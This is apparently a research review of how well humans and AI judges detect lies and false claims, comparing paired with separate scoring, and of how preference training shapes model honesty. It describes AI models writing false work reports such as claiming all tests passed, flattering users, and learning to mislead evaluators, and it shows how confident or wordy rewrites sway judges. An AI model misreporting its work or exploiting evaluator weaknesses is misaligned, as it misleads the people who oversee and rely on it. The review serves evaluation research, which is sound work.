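The average ratings of the soccer clips show the same pattern. The true clip has the higher rating in 10 of the 14 same-player pairs (71%) and 115 of the 182 pairs of different players (63%). With so few players, chance could easily explain this difference. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) warn in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* that experiments with too few speakers risk peculiar results that others can't reproduce.

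One person would probably gain much less, because averaging 117 people's ratings removes most of their individual noise. If that noise is independent from clip toclip, matching the clips by player raises the accuracy of one person's separate ratings by less than half a percentage point. A direct comparison could do better if it also canceled that person's own impression of the player, but Englert and Schweizer did not test direct comparisons.

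### When a truthful baseline fails

Police interviewers often use a technique called baselining. They first get a statement they know or assume to be true, then look for changes in the statement they want to assess. Unlike a forced choice, baselining doesn't guarantee that either statement is a lie, so the evaluator still needs a threshold for calling a statement a lie.

The signal detection model shows when a baseline should help. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the baseline and the noise in the new statement. An evaluator who uses the baseline perfectly subtracts only the part of it that predicts the new statement, which raises sensitivity from d′ to

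d′/√(1 − ρ²).

A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 improves sensitivity by 15%, and a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles it. But an evaluator who subtracts the whole baseline has a sensitivity of d′/√(2(1 − ρ)), which is lower than d′ whenever ρ is below 0.5. A baseline can therefore make someone worse at detecting lies if they treat every difference from it as suspicious.

The experimental results are mixed. *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* found that people's true statements had more detail than their own truthful baselines, while their lies had less. That pattern could help an evaluator who knew to look for it.

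People don't necessarily notice such patterns. In an exploratory analysis in *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines*, Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2023) found that truth tellers added more details about sounds and times to their second statement than liars did. Observers did not notice this, and those who saw a truthful baseline were worse at recognizing truths and no better at recognizing lies. They may have made the error described in the model, mistaking ordinary differences between two true statements for signs of lying.

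Liars can also change how much they say to make their statements match. Verigin and colleagues (2019), in *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, gave 144 students both, one or neither of two errands, photographing a campus café and looking for a woman at a bus stop. All the students then had to claim that they had done both. Coders counted the details of perception, place and time in each account. The averages for the four groups, some of them calculated from the published totals, were:

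| What the student told | Details in first account | Details in second account |
|---|---|---|
| Two truths | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| A truth, then a lie | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| A lie, then a truth | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Two lies | 25.4 | 21.6 |

Students who told two truths gave 11.5 more details in the first account than students who told two lies, and 13.6 more in the second. But when the same student told one truth and one lie, the truth had only 4.4 or 1.3 more details. Going by the number of details, it would have been harder to tell a student's lie from the same student's truth than to tell a student who lied twice from one who told the truth twice.

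The evidence that lies became more detailed when told alongside truths comes from exploratory tests, and students who had run one errand may have borrowed details from it for their lie. Neither of the two studies of comparable baselines found that liars matched their lies to the baseline, or that giving a baseline statement changed the later one. Still, pairing statements from the same speaker removes differences in manner between speakers but risks shrinking the difference that reveals the lie.

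### What carries over to AI text

AI responses have no face or voice, but that probably doesn't make them harder to judge than human speech. Bond and DePaulo found that people were least accurate with silent video, and that accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, audio and video with sound. In the 2026 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, people who read transcripts recognized 59% of truths and 39% of lies, compared with 58% and 37% for those who watched the videos.

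Written style could mislead evaluators the way a speaker's manner does. If one model usually sounds more confident than another, an evaluator may keep judging it more honest. Two responses from the same model are more alike in style, so comparing them should reduce this error.

Truth bias may be weaker for AI text, depending on its cause. If it comes from reluctance to call someone a liar, people may feel less of it when judging software. But if truth bias is an informed guess, evaluators who have read many honest reports should still tend to believe the next one. In five comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, people called statements truthful less often when they read them than when they saw and heard the speaker. The 2026 experiment found no such difference.

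The clues that work for human lies may not work for AI responses. People's true accounts tend to contain more detail than their false ones, partly because they can draw on memories of what they saw and heard. A language model, however, can write a detailed account of tests it never ran. A difference in detail between two of its reports might reflect only the prompt or chance variation in length.

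The 54% figure is a poor guide to how well evaluators could detect dishonesty in AI work, because the people in these experiments had no evidence to check. Outside the laboratory, people rarely discover a lie from the speaker's behavior at the time. According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, they usually find out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, recommend looking for contradictions with the person's earlier statements or with other known facts. The soccer players made the same claim in both clips, so viewers could compare little besides how they said it. An evaluator has more evidence to use when work reports contradict each other.

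## Do AI judges make better decisions from pairs or from single responses?

AI judges are usually more accurate at picking the better of two ordinary responses when they see both than when they score each separately, partly because separate scores often tie. When the worse response looked more polished or confident, several older judges did better with separate scores, though the difference was small for the strongest of them. These studies measured general quality, instruction-following, the merit of scientific papers or the correctness of proofs, but not dishonesty.

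### What tied scores hide

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and an AI judge picks one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge, GPT-5, scored four responses to each prompt separately, from 0 to 100. Landesberg checked these scores against reference scores supplied with the data, which stand in for true quality.

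The two sets of scores correlated .47 across all responses, but only .27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the responses were good or all were bad, which doesn't help a judge choose among a prompt's responses. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice.

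Landesberg also showed 7,000 pairs to GPT-5 and asked whether A was better, B was better, or they tied. The table compares these verdicts with the separate scores for the same pairs.

| | Separate scores | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge had a preference | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

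In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score when it rated them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it saw the two responses together, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore tell apart many responses that it had scored equally. Yes-or-no verdicts lose information in the same way.

Finer scores might recover some of that information without a comparison. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), AI judges rated political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as fear of immigration or the negativity of a campaign ad. The ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8. Paired comparisons measured these qualities better than the plain ratings.

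But a language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it gives one, and Licht and colleagues also used those probabilities to calculate an average score. For example, if a judge gives one text a 60% probability of a 6 and a 40% probability of a 7, the average is 6.4. If it gives another text 90% for a 6 and 10% for a 7, the average is 6.1. The judge would report a 6 for both texts, but the averages distinguish them. These averages did as well as paired comparisons or better, as signal detection theory predicts for graded ratings.

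Breaking ties doesn't always improve accuracy much. When Landesberg averaged five GPT-5 scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In another small test, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

Comparing pairs also did worse than scoring responses separately in a small test by Landesberg. Judges compared every pair among four responses, which takes six comparisons instead of four ratings. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, and the comparisons used about twice as much text. These results come from only 100 and 40 prompts, and they are hard to reconcile with the main study, where GPT-5's separate scores did far worse.

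*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared AI judges with human ratings of replies to hateful posts and found no significant overall difference between judging replies in pairs and rating them separately. Many judges gave every reply the same score, so their separate ratings could not be used to tell which reply was better. When judges varied their scores, separate ratings could be clearly better than pairs. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with people about which reply was more coherent was .353 with separate ratings and .245 with pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

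### Better order or better-placed scores?

Paired comparison can also look better because it spreads scores across the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also chose the better paper in 1,160 pairs. Huang and Zhou turned the choices into scores with Elo, a chess rating system in which the winner takes points from the loser. A paper gained 16 points for beating an equally rated paper and about 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

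The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Separate ratings had a correlation of .422 with human reviewers' scores and an AUC of .682, compared with .410 and .672 for Elo. But when Huang and Zhou used each method to reject every paper it scored below 6, separate ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

The difference came from how the scores were spread. GPT-4o-mini put 97% of its ratings between 6 and 8, so almost no paper fell below the cutoff of 6. Huang and Zhou had rescaled the Elo scores so that the lowest-rated paper got a 1 and the highest a 10, which put many papers below the cutoff.

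They then repeated the test on 11,513 submissions, this time with a separate cutoff for each method so that each rejected 59.5% of the papers, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. Separate ratings now agreed slightly better with the reviewers than Elo did (.112 against .079 on the same kind of agreement scale) and used only about a quarter as many model calls. On the 232 papers, averaging five ratings per paper, which used as much compute as Elo, raised the correlation with reviewers' scores to .482.

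An honesty judge could have the same problem. If it gives nearly every work report a 6 or 7, a cutoff of 4 will catch almost no dishonest reports, even if they tend to score lower than honest ones. Moving the cutoff would help more than switching to pairs. Stretching a ranking to fill a 1-to-10 scale would create a different problem, because the lowest-ranked report would get a 1 even if every report were honest.

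Huang and Zhou's correction also requires knowing the true share of weak papers, and someone reviewing outputs for honesty seldom knows what share are dishonest. Even with the correction, none of the methods was more accurate than rejecting every paper. Results also varied with the judge, and no method's correlation with reviewers exceeded .14 when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini.

The evidence for pairs is stronger when the goal is to rank whole systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four judges compare the responses of 12 AI systems with those of one fixed system. The lower bounds for the reliability of the results were .934 and .824. Both were above the upper bounds for separate scores, which ranged from .600 to .798, but a highly reliable ranking can still be wrong.

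A ranking built on wins also ignores how large each difference is. Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that ignoring size can be worthwhile when an AI judge's scores are unstable. But size can matter a great deal for honesty. A model could rank above its rival by being slightly more candid in 90 reports out of 100, even if it told serious lies in the other ten and its rival told none.

### When the worse answer looks better

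*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against pairs. It tests the same judges on two sets of response pairs for which people had chosen the better response. One set, MT-Bench, contains ordinary chatbot answers. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. In one of these pairs, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the worse one lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and several other uses.

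Each judge either chose between the two answers or scored them separately, and the higher-scoring answer won. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched people's choices. It also includes RewardBench-Chat, another set of ordinary answers.

| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial: separate | LLMBar-Adversarial: pairs | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: pairs | RewardBench-Chat: separate | RewardBench-Chat: pairs |
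|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

All four judges were more accurate with pairs than with separate scores on ordinary answers, but less accurate on LLMBar-Adversarial. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was more accurate with separate scores on both MT-Bench and LLMBar-Adversarial, though the paper gives conflicting figures for its paired accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial.

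Ties probably exaggerate the advantage of pairs on MT-Bench, where the researchers used whole-number scores and counted two equal scores as a verdict of "tie". On the other two sets, they used probability-weighted averages, which are rarely equal. GPT-4o scored 17.1 points higher with pairs than with single responses on MT-Bench, but only 3.6 points higher on RewardBench-Chat. All four judges still did better with pairs on RewardBench-Chat, so ties don't explain the whole advantage.

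On LLMBar-Adversarial, comparing responses lowered accuracy by 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 but only 1.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was right only 36.1% of the time with pairs, which is worse than guessing, so the worse answer's attractive feature influenced it more than the actual difference in quality. Applying the forced-choice formula, Φ(d′/√2), to both formats gives a rough measure of how much more that feature counted in a direct comparison. By this measure, comparing reduced d′, the separation between good and bad answers, by 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.43 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for GPT-4o. Comparing therefore seems to increase the feature's influence less in stronger judges. These models are all old now, and the trend may not continue in newer ones.

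The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the bad answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong paired verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the bad answer's weaknesses. Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 31.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 85.9% to 83.1% for GPT-4o.

Their remedy, PRePair, changes what the judge can see while it explains. It works in three steps:

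1. The judge reads the instruction and response A, and writes a short assessment of A.
2. It does the same for response B, without seeing A.
3. It then sees both responses and both assessments, and chooses.

In the artificial intelligence example, GPT-3.5 chose the long list over the vacuum cleaner when it explained both answers together, because the list was broader. When it assessed the list alone, it identified that the instruction was to give one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

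PRePair raised accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial by an average of about 11 points across six judges. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. In a control test, GPT-3.5 wrote the same two assessments with both responses in view and reached only 37.6%, so most of its gain came from examining each response alone rather than from writing more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate when they simply scored each response separately than when they used PRePair. On MT-Bench, PRePair lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.6 points for GPT-4, and made little difference for the other two judges.

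### Are separate scores robust or just coarse?

Tripathi and colleagues tested how distractor features, which are appealing but irrelevant to the question, affect AI judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred, then told another model to make the losing response more confident, wordier or more flattering while keeping all its factual claims, including false ones. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

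Averaged across four open-weight judges, confidence, wordiness and flattery had almost the same effect. Confidence flipped 35.5% of paired verdicts and 9.0% of verdicts from separate scores, wordiness flipped 35.2% and 9.3%, and flattery flipped 34.9% and 9.7%. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant to confidence. It flipped 42.5% of paired verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 33.3% from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 25.5% from Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 41.0% from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

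Tripathi and colleagues did not check whether the judges' original verdicts were right, so a flip shows only that a verdict changed, not that it became wrong. A judge that never flips isn't necessarily accurate either, since a judge that ignored the responses entirely would never flip.

Coarse scores could also produce a low flip rate. When the researchers used two responses that followed formatting instructions equally well, judges that scored them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A tie was the right answer, but a judge that gives almost everything the same score will also get these cases right and will rarely flip.

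Suppose a confident tone makes every response seem 0.3 points better, but the judge reports only whole numbers. If its impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, 30% of the scores will rise by a full point and 70% won't change. Most pairs will therefore still tie, and the separate scores will look robust. But the average score will rise by 0.3 points, just as it would on a finer scale, so an estimate of a model's honesty based on thousands of ratings would still be biased.

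*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a bias in AI judges of recorded speech that did not show in their separate scores. One judge gave louder and normal versions of a recording the same scores but chose the louder version in 59.1% of pairs. Judges also preferred speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of pairs, though their separate scores showed no consistent preference for it. Comparing may have created part of that preference, but researchers can't check this when a judge's scores never change.

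A separate experiment by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this objection better because it measured accuracy. They wrote prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. For each prompt, one response followed all three rules, and others broke one, two or three. A program could check which rules each response followed, so the right answer did not depend on anyone's opinion.

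Without a distractor, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B could usually identify the better response in both formats, especially when the worse one broke more rules. When the researchers added a distractor by making only the worse response sound more confident, paired accuracy fell sharply, particularly when that response broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. Coarse scores can't explain this result, because a tie between the two responses counted as an error.

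The result is good evidence that comparing responses can distract a judge from a flaw it can see when it reads one response alone. But a judge can check a formatting rule by reading one response, so the experiment didn't test how a conflicting report can help. It also used only two judges, both from 2024, and one distractor.

Distractors can also affect model rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the responses of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more confident, those models rose considerably in a ranking built from pairs. Their positions changed less in a ranking built from separate scores.

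### The order of the responses

A judge that compares two responses may favor one because of its position. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments when shown each pair in both orders. Such verdicts give almost no information about how the judge assesses the responses themselves, even if those assessments would be useful.

The effect of order is smaller in stronger judges but can still be large. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell correct mathematical proofs from incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to write proofs, the figures were 94.9% when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second.

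Most researchers deal with this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use

p′ = ½(p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to response A being better when A comes first, and p₂ is the same probability when A comes second. If p₁ is 80% and p₂ is 40%, the result is 60%. A judge that always picks the first response has p₁ = 100% and p₂ = 0%, so its result is 50%, which favors neither response.

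Averaging a judge's results over both orders removes the unfairness caused by position bias but may not raise accuracy much. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 77% over the two orders. Under the signal detection model, a judge with the same accuracy in each order would be right about 78% of the time if it had no position bias. Position bias decides many individual verdicts, but when the orders are balanced, it favors the right answer almost as often as the wrong one.

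*FormalRewardBench* reports that judges did worse with pairs than with separate scores, but it counts a paired verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. This makes the test much harder for pairs, because a judge guessing at random would be right in both orders 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a single order. The finding therefore doesn't show that separate scores led to better decisions.

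Some current judges may no longer have position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the seven 2026 language models it tested as judges in October, though wordiness biased them more than it biased a cheaper kind of judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, published a month earlier, found that the response in the first position had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, which was 1.23 times the typical difference between the systems being compared. Anyone using paired judges should still test each pair in both orders.

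Absolute ratings can have a similar problem. A judge may favor a score because of where it appears in the rubric (the instructions that define each score). *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this bias by reordering the scores so that each one appears equally often in every position.

### Verdicts that change or go in circles

An AI judge may also give different verdicts when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdicts hardly varied for about half the pairs, but for one pair 56% differed from the most common verdict. The figure could exceed 50% because the judge could also answer "tie".

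Separate scores were noisy as well. A response's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference between two scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, more than twice the average gap between the responses (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other).

Yagubyan concludes that forcing judges to pick a winner exaggerates tiny differences, because the judges picked winners even though the two sets of responses had statistically indistinguishable scores. But that test only compared the sets across all 29 tasks combined. If each set was slightly better on half the tasks, the two would score the same overall, and the judges could still be right to pick a winner on each task. The study had no human verdicts on these pairs, so it can't show how many of the judges' choices were justified.

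Turning off the randomness in the judges' output reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the question also helped, with the majority of 11 verdicts matching the majority of all 50 in 95% of simulations. But rewording the question changed the winner in 5 of 20 cases. Repetition doesn't correct this or a preference for confident prose. The seven 2026 judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts, so instability seems to be a smaller problem for current judges.

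Paired verdicts can also be circular, as human choices sometimes are. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not prefer A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would produce a circle in 25% of groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

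*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explains why circular preferences matter for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed baseline. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A wins against baseline B but loses against baseline C. A reviewer who compared every work report with the same reference report could get different results by choosing a different reference.

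*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as an inconsistency when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that matters.

Consistency can help researchers decide which judges to trust. Qian and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability estimate for each judge, which gives more influence to judges whose verdicts closely fit the common ranking. On ordinary text evaluation, this worked better than weighting all judges equally, but it could backfire in an honesty review where most judges share a bias. A judge that always chose the more confident report would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and if the other judges tended to choose the same way, the method would treat it as one of the most reliable.

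### What the judges had to detect

None of the researchers in these experiments established what a response's author represented as true and then asked judges to identify dishonest responses in both formats. Tripathi and colleagues leave even factual accuracy to future work. *FormalRewardBench* tests correctness, but an incorrect proof may be an honest mistake.

Dishonest work reports, like the bad answers in LLMBar-Adversarial, look better than they are, which is a reason to expect older judges to do worse with pairs than with separate ratings. But the judge can read the instruction that a bad LLMBar answer breaks, while a false claim about test results may be detectable only from a log or a conflicting report. Separate ratings can also fail when that evidence is missing or the judge ignores it. Advani's judges rated conversations one at a time and still tended to favor false claims of success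 over admitted failures.

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) studies something closer to dishonesty. It compares a model's ordinary reasoning with reasoning the model wrote after receiving a hint, when it may have invented steps to reach an answer it already had. Small AI judges were close to guessing on single pieces of reasoning and performed well more consistently on pairs. However, the judges were scored against another model's quality ratings, not against evidence that the steps were invented. The researchers also reported accuracy for single pieces of reasoning but AUC and the quality of the top choice for pairs, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

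## What does training on preference comparisons do to a model's honesty?

Training on paired comparisons makes a model produce more of whatever evaluators choose, so it reinforces any lie they prefer to the alternative. Pairing is probably not the main cause of dishonesty, though, because models have also learned to flatter or mislead people when developers trained them on single ratings, rubric scores or program tests. Most of these failures arose because evaluators couldn't check the claims or weren't asked about honesty. Most of the evidence concerns factual errors or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and only the experiments with lie detectors measured something close to dishonesty.

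### From a rater's choice to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the gap between two scores matches how often raters prefer one response to the other.
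3. The model in training, called the policy, writes new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the original model.

Suppose that raters can't see the coding agent's test log, and that they choose "All tests passed" over the report that admits two failures 60% of the time. The reward model will then give the false report a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The third step can turn this small lead into a strong habit. If the penalty has weight β, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of writing the false report by

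e^(lead/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of writing the false report rather than the other one rise about 58-fold. A policy that started by writing the two equally often would end up writing the false one 98% of the time. Real training usually stops before this point, but it still shifts the policy toward the false report.

A lie can also win a comparison because the other report is a more brazen lie. The data then show that a false report won, but not that both reports were false. The reward model can still learn to give the winning report a low score if that report loses to honest ones in other pairs. If honest reports rarely appear in the comparisons, the policy mostly learns which lies people prefer.

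### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 paired choices from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, then used these features to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

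They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a correction with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but agreement still scored higher 45% of the time for the misconceptions that Claude 2 was most likely to call true. The reward model may also have failed to recognize those misconceptions as false.

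Crowd-workers who compared the explained corrections with the persuasive responses also tended to choose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. Nobody rated the same responses one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether the paired format contributed to their errors.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues kept the format but changed the question by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then produced less sycophancy than it did with the unmodified reward model. The evaluator's criterion therefore matters, whatever the format of its training data.

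Sycophancy isn't always dishonest, because a model may share the user's mistake. But one test used 15 poems whose authors the AI assistants could name correctly. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error. That comes closer to dishonesty, because the answers contradicted information the models had.

Later work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than the 2023 results might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how agreeable the winning and losing responses were in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the winner was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

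The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Raters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. All three datasets consist of comparisons, so the comparison format alone can't explain why raters rewarded this agreement in one and slightly penalized it in another. The datasets also had different raters, instructions and prompts.

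Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine model-test combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

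On the opinion test, OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users rose by 2.2 points during preference training. Its largest rise, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. This reward was absolute, since each answer passed or failed on its own. The study doesn't show why agreement rose. It also doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause, because larger models that had already been through it wrote many of the examples used in fine-tuning.

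### Did single ratings prevent the problem?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd-workers to rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, and another to answer yes-or-no questions about specific errors. Each worker saw two responses at a time but judged each separately, without having to choose the better one. The researchers told the models to answer either assertively or hesitantly. They also carefully checked 300 responses themselves.

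The workers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in hesitant ones. They thought hesitant responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. More assertive responses also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of .68. Forced choice can't explain the workers' mistakes, because they gave absolute ratings. Seeing two responses together might still have influenced them, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated each response alone.

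The study measured factual accuracy, and the errors in its responses may all have been honest mistakes. Still, a dishonest model could benefit from the same weakness. Tripathi and colleagues later found that a confident tone changed AI judges' verdicts more often when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. Comparison may therefore worsen this weakness in AI judges, although it doesn't cause it.

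In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used imperfect feedback to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged one output at a time, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they approved incorrect outputs.

| What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
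|---|---|---|
| Answers scored by a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Answers scored by a model of how people judged answers and their supporting arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs became hardly more correct, but people approved them more often. Some answers included invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The result appeared with both a comparison-based reward and a pass-or-fail reward that involved no comparisons.

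Another result supports the view that the missing information is to blame. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests (34 per problem on average), the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. Both rewards graded programs in the same pass-or-fail format but differed in how thoroughly they checked the work.

The original result has since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code. The code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, but it can still learn to sound correct. They also report that about 35% of the programming prompts were incomplete.

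The critics repeated only the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. With a newer model and the bugs fixed, training greatly improved the answers and did not make them misleading. The other two results in the table remain untested. The critics don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment didn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong.

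### When ratings and comparisons disagree

None of these studies trained one model on ratings and another on comparisons of the same responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this for general quality in *Peering Through Preferences*. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response was rated higher.

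| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and paired comparisons gave different results on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other didn't. When neither produced a tie, people's ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses about a third of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. Agreement between one person's paired choices and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

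The format may also affect what people value, but the examples conflict. According to the paper's summary, people gave denser responses higher ratings but favored accuracy when comparing. In one of its detailed examples, people preferred the denser response when comparing but marked it down when rating.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. They measured how often the chosen responses beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

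Under each format, therefore, the model trained on that format did better, though the difference under ratings was tiny. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate the improvement. An honesty test can avoid this by checking responses against evidence from outside both formats, such as a test log.

### Thumbs-up buttons, unpaired labels and rubrics

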